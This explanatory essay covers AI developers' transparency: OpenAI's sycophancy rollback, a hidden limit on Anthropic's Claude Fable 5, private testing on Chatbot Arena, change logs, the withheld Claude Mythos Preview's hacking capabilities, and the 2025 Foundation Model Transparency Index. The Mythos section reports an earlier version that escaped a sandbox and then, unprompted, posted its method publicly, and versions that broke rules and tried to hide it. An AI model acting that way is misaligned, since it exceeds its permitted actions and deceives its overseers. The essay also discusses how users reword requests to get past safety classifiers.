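After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the updates' known limitations. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to stop a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback, which might reveal problems that click counts miss.

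Near the end of the same post, OpenAI makes a weaker promise about announcements, saying only that it would "try" to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. This leaves the company to decide which changes are meaningful, even though it had just misjudged one.

Whether OpenAI has kept the promise is unconfirmed. Its release notes alone can't show this, because they list the changes OpenAI chose to announce, and nobody outside the company has a list of the changes it made. An outsider could send ChatGPT the same few hundred prompts every day and look for changes in its answers that match no announcement. That would catch a large change in tone, but would probably miss the loss of an ability that none of the prompts tested.

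By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. It describes its safety testing in system cards only for big launches, so the original safety evaluation of GPT-4o covered a version several updates older than the one in use that spring.

### Claude Fable 5: a limit on page 13

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of what it could do in fields such as hacking. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for risky requests.

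In its launch post, Anthropic named three subjects these classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Fable 5's answers to train a competing model). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests on these subjects instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

Anthropic described a fourth limit only in the card, not in the post, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 itself would still answer requests for help with building the most advanced language models, but less effectively, and Anthropic wrote that this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

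Both percentages are small, but the second implies that the limit heavily affected a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have received worse answers. They may well have sent more than average, which would lower the share, but an AI laboratory could still have had a substantial part of its work degraded without knowing.

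Anthropic said it worried that other developers would use Fable 5 to build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it also wanted a barrier against the people most willing to ignore those terms.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the limit "appalling", and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics would no longer be able to test the model properly. The objection was serious because a researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research might have tested the weakened version, with no sign of this in the answers, and published a score that was too low.

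Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic made the limit visible but did not remove it. In an apology reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Requests that trigger the limit now go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees this every time. Programmers who use the model through the API get a refusal with a reason, and can arrange for Opus to answer instead.

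### How accurate Simula's criticism is

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a "covert safeguard", a background security measure that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

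This was true of the limit at launch, as Anthropic itself had written, but it was out of date when Simula published it. Simula's summary mentions that Anthropic had shut both models down after a US government order, and *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page about the card by the software vendor Bike4Mind, dates the shutdown to 12 June. By then Anthropic had announced the visible version, which the summary doesn't mention. "Advanced tasks" is also too broad, since the limit applied only to work on frontier language models and not, for example, to advanced mathematics.

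Anthropic disclosed the limit publicly but didn't tell customers when it affected them. A customer who had read page 13 knew that some people would get worse answers but couldn't tell whether he was one of them. Whether the limit was covert depends on whether public disclosure is enough or the company also had to tell the people affected when it happened.

The disclosure reached few people directly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the restriction wasn't in the model's documentation. If a journalist writing about the limit could miss it in the card, an ordinary customer had little chance of finding it. A sentence in the launch post would have reached many more people.

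Simula also says that Anthropic reported declines in some test results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. According to Simula's summary, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the model had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) only partly supports this complaint. Its executive summary mentions the weaker answers on suicide and self-harm, just after saying that the models generally perform much like earlier ones, but it omits the sevenfold increase.

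Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compare with competitors' and on whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

Anthropic also updated the card quickly. The 11 June version opens with a list of changes, which notes that an earlier version described a different safeguard. But Anthropic replaced the old description in the main text, so readers who want its exact wording must look in Willison's post or Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

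### The case for an invisible limit

Anthropic explained that when a safeguard is visible, users can see which requests trigger the classifier and reword them until they get through. To withstand this, the developer has to broaden the classifier, which then also catches many harmless requests. An invisible limit can be much narrower, and Anthropic could get one ready sooner.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* but thinks the decision was a bad mistake. He objects that people will suspect the limit far more often than it applies. If anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning can wonder whether Anthropic has sabotaged it, a limit on 0.03% of queries may cast doubt on 3% of them. He would prefer a visible switch to Opus in ten times as many cases. His figures are illustrative, since nobody measured how many users were suspicious,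 but people on Twitter immediately claimed with confidence that the true rate must be far above 0.03%.

Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, and doesn't always understand the effects. That is true of training in general. But a tendency from training is present no matter who tests the model. Anthropic's limit took effect only when it detected a certain purpose, so tests of ordinary programming would have shown nothing unusual.

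The security argument is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had given visible notice for cyberattack and biology from the first day, and attackers have at least as much reason to probe those safeguards. The fourth limit was different because a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust and Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly.

Visible safeguards also have a drawback, and Anthropic warned that the change would bring more false alarms. An Understanding AI article reported that on 10 June, the question "What is protein?" was enough to make Fable 5 switch to Opus. By the time the article was published, the same question got a normal answer. The mistake was absurd, but the user could see it, and users can report mistakes they see. If the biology filter had worked silently, the user would have got a slightly worse answer and perhaps blamed the model.

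### Models without names

The LMArena ranking that Google cited for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that hiding the names keeps the votes unbiased, since people might otherwise favour a company they like.

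Developers also enter unreleased models under invented names. Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, confirmed doing this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They put several private versions of Cohere models on the site to find out how much a developer gains by entering many versions and publishing only the best score. Voters compared the answers without knowing that Cohere had made the models or was running an experiment. From this and simulations, the researchers concluded that publishing only the best score systematically inflates a developer's rating.

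"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, analysed 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few developers test many versions privately and withdraw any scores they didn't like. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

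A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose all the versions are equally good, with a true rating of μ. Their measured ratings will still differ by chance, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If these errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best measured rating will on average be

μ + c × σ

where c is about 0.85 for three versions and about 2.0 for 27. With an error of 10 points, a developer that enters 27 identical models and publishes the best score can expect to gain about 20 points for nothing. With three versions, the limit that Singh and colleagues suggest, it would gain about 8. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage comes from choosing a better model, but the published score will still tend to be too high. The researchers' main remedy is to publish every score permanently, so that readers can see how many attempts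 lie behind the best one.

Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model rated on the public leaderboard is the one customers get through the developer's API. Readers of Google's launch post for Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have known how many unpublished versions Google had tried, though Singh and colleagues didn't show that private testing had inflated the score Google advertised.

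Developers get the prompts that people type as well as their votes. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer can therefore learn what the site's visitors ask and what they like without making the model better at anything else, much as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up clicks.

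Cohere has an interest in these findings because it competes with the companies the paper criticises, and the study began after its staff noticed that the site was showing one of their models less often than closed ones. The researchers disclose this, and several of them work at universities. They also accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since a developer may need to try out a model before announcing it.

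The secrecy itself does little harm to the people who vote, since they came to compare unknown models, unlike ChatGPT's users in April 2025, who didn't know they were testing anything. Anonymous testing does give the public access to a model before any documentation exists, but it gives an attacker little help because he can't choose which model answers him. The secrecy is also needed only until the test ends, so at launch a developer can publish the invented names and all the scores without biasing anyone's vote.

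### When an ability disappears

Unannounced changes harm people most when they have built their work around what a model does. *Found Capabilities*, an essay for software developers on tianpan.co, gives the example of a customer who emails a company to ask why its sales assistant has stopped drafting confidentiality agreements. The company never knew the assistant could draft them. The customer had discovered the ability and come to depend on it before a routine update to the underlying model removed it.

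The essay gives no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. A company tests the features it planned, so if an unplanned ability disappears, the tests still pass and nobody at the company notices.

Unannounced updates are a problem for the discovery position. If users find many of a model's abilities after release, as they did with GPT-3, the developer has no tests for those abilities and can remove them by accident. A developer that relies on the public to find out what its model can do therefore has even more reason to announce changes to the model, because users will have to check it again.

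### Change logs

Ethan Mollick complained in 2023 that AI companies gave users no documentation. As a partial remedy, he suggested in an April 2026 post on X that companies publish a change log with each model card, showing task by task what the new version does better, does differently or no longer does properly. The proposal is known mainly from gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Proposes AI Model 'Changelog' for Task-Level Performance Tracking* (2026), an AI-generated article that adds much detail of its own.

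One of the article's examples is a model that writes better Python than its predecessor but summarises legal documents less well. An overall score may not show the decline. If a model gains ten points on half the tasks in a test and loses eight on the other half, its average rises by one point. The developer can then truthfully announce an improvement, though a law firm would want to know if the eight-point loss included legal summaries.

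The ChatGPT user who complained on a forum about GPT-4o's flattery had asked for something similar a year earlier. The user asked when people would get an account of how the model changed from day to day, and wrote that a post on Twitter wasn't enough.

Part of a change log would be easy to produce, because a developer can run the same automated tests on the old and new versions and publish both results. Choosing which tasks to include is harder. A log with thousands of entries would be useless to most readers, while a short one might omit the task that a particular customer cares about. The developer would also have to disclose what had got worse, and its competitors would quote it.

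A log of test results wouldn't have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI had no launch test for it and the other results looked good. A log that also listed changes to training would have been more useful, since the new signal from users' ratings might have led someone to suspect the problem. Anthropic, by contrast, knew about Fable 5's limit and could have put it at the top of any log, though customers would still have needed a message when the limit affected them.

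Developers could also let users add to the list of tasks. If a customer reports that a model has stopped drafting confidentiality agreements, the company can turn the complaint into a test, run it on every later version and publish the result in the log.

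## Claude Mythos Preview: capabilities published, model withheld

Google and xAI released models in 2025 and documented them weeks later. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic instead published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. The card is 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026).

Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it was unusually good at breaking into software. The company published an account of the model's capabilities before any general release, as people who hold the disclosure position ask developers to do. But when only a few dozen organisations can use a model, the public can't explore it and has trouble checking the developer's claims.

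### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February, after spending 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done such a check before. The public first heard of the model in March, when Fortune reported its existence after a data leak (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

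In its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven partners that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered free use worth up to $100 million, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

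The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block any, because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers.

In a footnote to the card, Anthropic explained that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to withhold the model. Under that policy, it had considered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and automated AI research, and had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a different danger, which it found in other tests.

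### What Anthropic reported about hacking

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the program or input that uses it. The card's section on hacking is seven pages long, compared with 39 on the model's welfare. Most of the technical detail is in a blog post from the same day by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

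The standard tests had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic ran 35 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and the model solved every one in all ten tries. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

A test on the Firefox browser showed a bigger difference. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of Firefox, and asked it to turn them into exploits. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview managed it 181 times in 250. But nearly all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the figure measures how reliably it could exploit a weakness and is only weak evidence of how many ways into Firefox it had found. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. The test also left out the outer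 barrier that normally confines an attack on the browser.

Anthropic also had the model look for flaws in current software. Carlini and colleagues report that it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

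Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model to do this. The ability came from general training, as GPT-3's ability to write Python had, but this time the developer looked for it and measured it before ordinary customers could discover it.

Anthropic also reported failures. Outside testers found that an early version could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial network or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs safely).

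The card also describes incidents with earlier versions. In one test, the model was told to break out of a closed-off computer and message a researcher. It did both and then, without being told to, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic saw no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

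### Three levels of detail

Whether a document like this helps attackers depends on how detailed it is. A developer can disclose that a capability exists, how strong it is, and how to obtain it. Details about how to obtain it include the prompts and tools that bring it out, the training that produces it, and any exploits the model has already written.

| Level of detail | What Anthropic published in April | What it held back |
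|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | The model can find unknown flaws and exploit them without human help | Nothing that has since come to light |
| How strong it is | Scores, failures, costs and comparisons with older models | The affected products and severity for most of the flaws |
| How to obtain it | The general test set-up, and full explanations of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed | The model, how to train one like it, and the details of over 99% of the flaws |

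Carlini and colleagues withheld those details because the software's maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published 15 cryptographic hashes, which are short strings, each computed from a report or an exploit. In practice, nobody can work back from a hash to the document or write a second document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of telling the maintainers about the flaw.

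When a document comes out, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. Until then the hash shows only that some file exists, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the file could be empty.

### Warning attackers and warning defenders

The argument against publishing is that it helps attackers, who have limited time and money and don't know which approaches will work. When a leading developer announces that a model can break into every major browser, attackers learn what to attempt and can try it with whatever model they can get. A hostile government may decide to build such a model itself.

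This is a weak argument for hiding that the capability exists. Criminals already had obvious reasons to try finding software flaws with AI, and a month earlier Anthropic had written publicly that Opus 4.6 was good at it.

Information about how strong a model is is more useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues, for example, reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, and that one complex exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A criminal can compare these figures with the cost of hiring an expert. But in April Anthropic wouldn't sell him access to the model, which made it safer to publish how strong it was.

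The argument is strongest against publishing methods. An attacker who has the details of an unfixed flaw can use it straight away. Even a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could turn a public notice of a flaw and the corrected code into a working exploit by itself, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

In October 2026, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Attackers could read about the flaws too, so organisations had to act quickly. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* describes how banks, airlines and government services rushed to protect themselves, while the American cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install the fix or take vulnerable systems offline.

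Supporters of publication reply that defenders need the warning and will otherwise learn of the capability from an attack. A hospital that installs security updates once a month, for instance, needs to know that a month has become too long. To judge that, it has to know that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is, but it doesn't need an exploit. The company that wrote the hospital's software does need details of the software's flaws, which Anthropic can send privately.

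The two arguments therefore conflict mostly over strength. Publishing the costs and scores seems right while attackers can't use the model, since defenders can act on the information at once. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to start searching their code with models already on sale, install updates faster, and plan for old software that nobody maintains. A security manager who had heard only that AI was "getting better at hacking" would have struggled to get a budget for any of this.

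### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview and could check part of Anthropic's account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

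In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI gave the models a large but fixed amount of computing power, and their performance was still rising when they had used it all.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out a long attack by itself, but they don't show how it would perform against a bank. The simulation had no security staff and none of the usual defensive tools, the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that its tests could not show whether the same was true of well-defended ones.

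AISI reported further results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after receiving a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in its development). It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cooling Tower is a second simulation, based on industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint (April) | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
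| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts at The Last Ones succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

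According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing partners had been using the newer checkpoint since 7 April. So AISI's first result, which people quoted as an independent check on Mythos Preview, came from a weaker version than the one the partners had.

Anthropic says in *Claude Project Glasswing* that it aims to give defenders a "head start". GPT-5.5 had caught up with the earlier checkpoint on The Last Ones by May, so by this measure the head start lasted only weeks. Epoch AI's broader comparison, which combined about 15 hacking tests into one index, suggests a longer one. It put the partners' version roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. The margins of error are wide, from three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from one to five for GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have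 comparable models within six to 12 months.

Criminals seem to have taken a little longer than OpenAI. The Romanian news site Digi24 wrote in *De ce tot pică internetul* that Google's security researchers reported in November 2026 what they called the first fully automated cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. That was seven months after Anthropic's announcement, though the report doesn't establish that the hackers had a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

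A head start over rival models helps defenders only to the extent that they use it to fix flaws, because finding more flaws does not protect anyone by itself. In April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

### The charge of marketing

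Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Anthropic had a good deal of money at stake, and Nolan reports that it confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in early June. Ars Technica was noncommittal about the danger, introducing it with the words "whatever the truth of this claim". R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) pointed out that the scores in the card came from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them.

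Anthropic chose who could test Mythos Preview, whereas any laboratory with the hardware could test GLM-5.2 once Z.ai had published its weights. Anthropic's partners were not ideal sources of evidence about the model, since they had free access and appeared in the launch announcement, but some were careful. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, promised only a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

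Some of Anthropic's evidence for its claim of thousands of serious flaws is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had contractors review 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sends the flaws with the highest ratings for human review first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the model may be less accurate on the rest.

In June, Epoch AI concluded that sceptics were partly right about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in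 a large program.

Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

The charge of hype does not hold for exploits, where Epoch AI found a large advance, much of it on tests that Anthropic had not designed. Exploits were also what worried Anthropic most, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and assemble them into a complete attack. Anthropic had a real reason to keep the model from the public, even if the announcement was good marketing and the company overstated how far ahead the model was at finding flaws.

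### GPT-2 in 2019

The sceptics also had a precedent in GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) compared the two models two days after Mythos Preview was announced.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote unusually coherent text, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published a paper with test results, sample texts and a small version of the model, but held back the full version, the training data and the training code. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the paper.

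OpenAI then released larger versions of the model in May and August and the full version in November. By August, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published their own full-size copy. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

So withholding GPT-2 gained about six months, and the danger didn't appear in that time. OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger, or the delay may have helped, since researchers used it to study how to detect machine-written text. The copy does show that publishing a capability's existence, its strength and much of the method can be enough for skilled outsiders to reproduce it.

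Anthropic's case for withholding its model in 2026 was stronger than OpenAI's in 2019. OpenAI was guessing at how people might misuse fluent text, while Anthropic could point to flaws in widely used software that the maintainers had confirmed and repaired. Anthropic could also expand access with less risk, because Mythos Preview stayed on servers where Anthropic or its cloud partners could cut a user off, whereas OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's weights after publishing them.

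### Wider release from June 2026

In April Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

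A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. Fable 5's design helps reconcile the two statements. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers without getting in the way of defenders. For Fable 5 it largely gave up on precision, and its classifiers send most requests in high-risk areas such as hacking to Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), described the result accurately.

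Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, and Penn accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests at first. The launch version also had a limit on AI research that users couldn't see. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic still did not disclose the size, design or training methods of either model.

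The June release made it riskier to publish how strong the models were. In April, an attacker who read Anthropic's scores had no way to use the model. From June, he could subscribe to a closely related model with only the classifiers in his way, and he could judge from the scores how much he would gain by getting past the classifiers.

After the government-ordered shutdown in June, Anthropic resumed offering models of this class. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply through the program for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of their requests blocked. The original Glasswing partners moved into a tier called Specialized Access. By 6 October, OpenAI had also restricted the most advanced hacking features of GPT-6 Astra.

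## The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index: how much the documents say

Anthropic's 244-page card for Mythos Preview is far from typical. To learn how much developers usually disclose, somebody has to check many companies' documents against the same list of questions. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT do this in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023 and scores companies from 0 to 100. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products.)

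Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* announced the index's third edition on 9 December 2025. The average score had fallen from 58 to about 40. That fall is weaker evidence than the index's findings on individual questions, such as how many companies published risk tests when they released a model.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as rules on use and monitoring. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it has published enough, so disclosing how much water it used in training counts as much as publishing its risk tests.

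Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) judged each company on one flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 or xAI's Grok 3. The team asked 23 companies to complete a report covering every indicator. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% a year earlier. One company replied that its staff were too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses, although the three top scorers also sell to businesses.

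For six important companies that sent no report, the researchers searched public documents. They also had an AI agent, built on Claude 4, search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found more than the researchers did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It returned some irrelevant material, so people had to check everything it found.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89% and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond, and many went on to argue their case by email and in meetings. This stage raised scores by almost ten points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs.

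### The scores

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
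| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

The average score is 40.69, which is given as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the website. One passage in the paper lists scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the average is consistent with 46 and 31 instead.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling to businesses disclose more because their customers take on a model's risks when they build products with it, and so ask more questions. The best-known American developers, apart from xAI, scored between 31 and 46. Publishing weights didn't make up for missing documents, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both released the weights of their flagship models and scored 32 and 26.

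### Did companies become more secretive?

Much of the 17-point fall comes from scoring a different set of companies. Judging by the changes in the table, the average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points, to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and the top scorer in 2024, with 85, was no longer in the sample.

The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team derived the other 36 from older ones. Some became harder to meet. In 2024 a company could earn a point by vaguely describing several things its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier, because the team asked for only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. So even the fall of five or six points isn't a reliable measure of how much more secretive companies became.

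Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, but the company wrote its own report in 2024 and didn't in 2025, and its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to discount, because Meta wrote its own report both times. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped disclosing which kinds of model behaviour it had tried to restrict.

The best evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

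The 2025 edition seems to have still been the latest in mid-October 2026. The Brazilian magazine Exame treated it as current on 13 October, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate publication, repeats the 2025 result. The scores therefore describe models from the first half of 2025, and xAI's 14 is for Grok 3, not for Grok 4 or the later models that xAI has documented.

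### Capabilities and risks

Few of the 100 indicators concern what a model can do and what could go wrong. On those, this is how many of the 13 companies earned the point:

| What the company had to publish | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of those it had trained for, considered or added | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

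To get credit in the index for testing capabilities and risks, a company had to run the tests before release and publish the results at release. Every company except Midjourney did this for capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did it for risks. Google's absence from that list is consistent with its late publication of the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since a high capability score helps to sell a model, while a published risk can help someone who sues the company.

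Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. Naming the testers lets readers ask them what access they had and how long they worked, though a firm that the developer chose and paid is not fully independent.

None of the 13 companies measured and reported train-test overlap well enough to get the point for it. This overlap is the share of a test's questions that also appear in the training data. A model that has seen a question in training may remember the answer, so its score may overstate how well it can solve new problems. OpenAI had already allowed for such overlap when it reported GPT-3's scores in 2020.

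### What makes a published result informative

A developer can publish a true score from which readers learn very little. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reviewed OpenAI's system card for that model, which came out in April 2026. One result he picks out is from TroubleshootingBench, a biology test, where the score rose from 36%, the same as human experts, to 50%. Whether OpenAI's models went from matching experts to clearly beating them in one release, as the scores suggest, depends on how the testers got those scores.

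Start with the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 36% chance of answering each question correctly, and the testers count a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The expected score is then

1 − (1 − 0.36)^k

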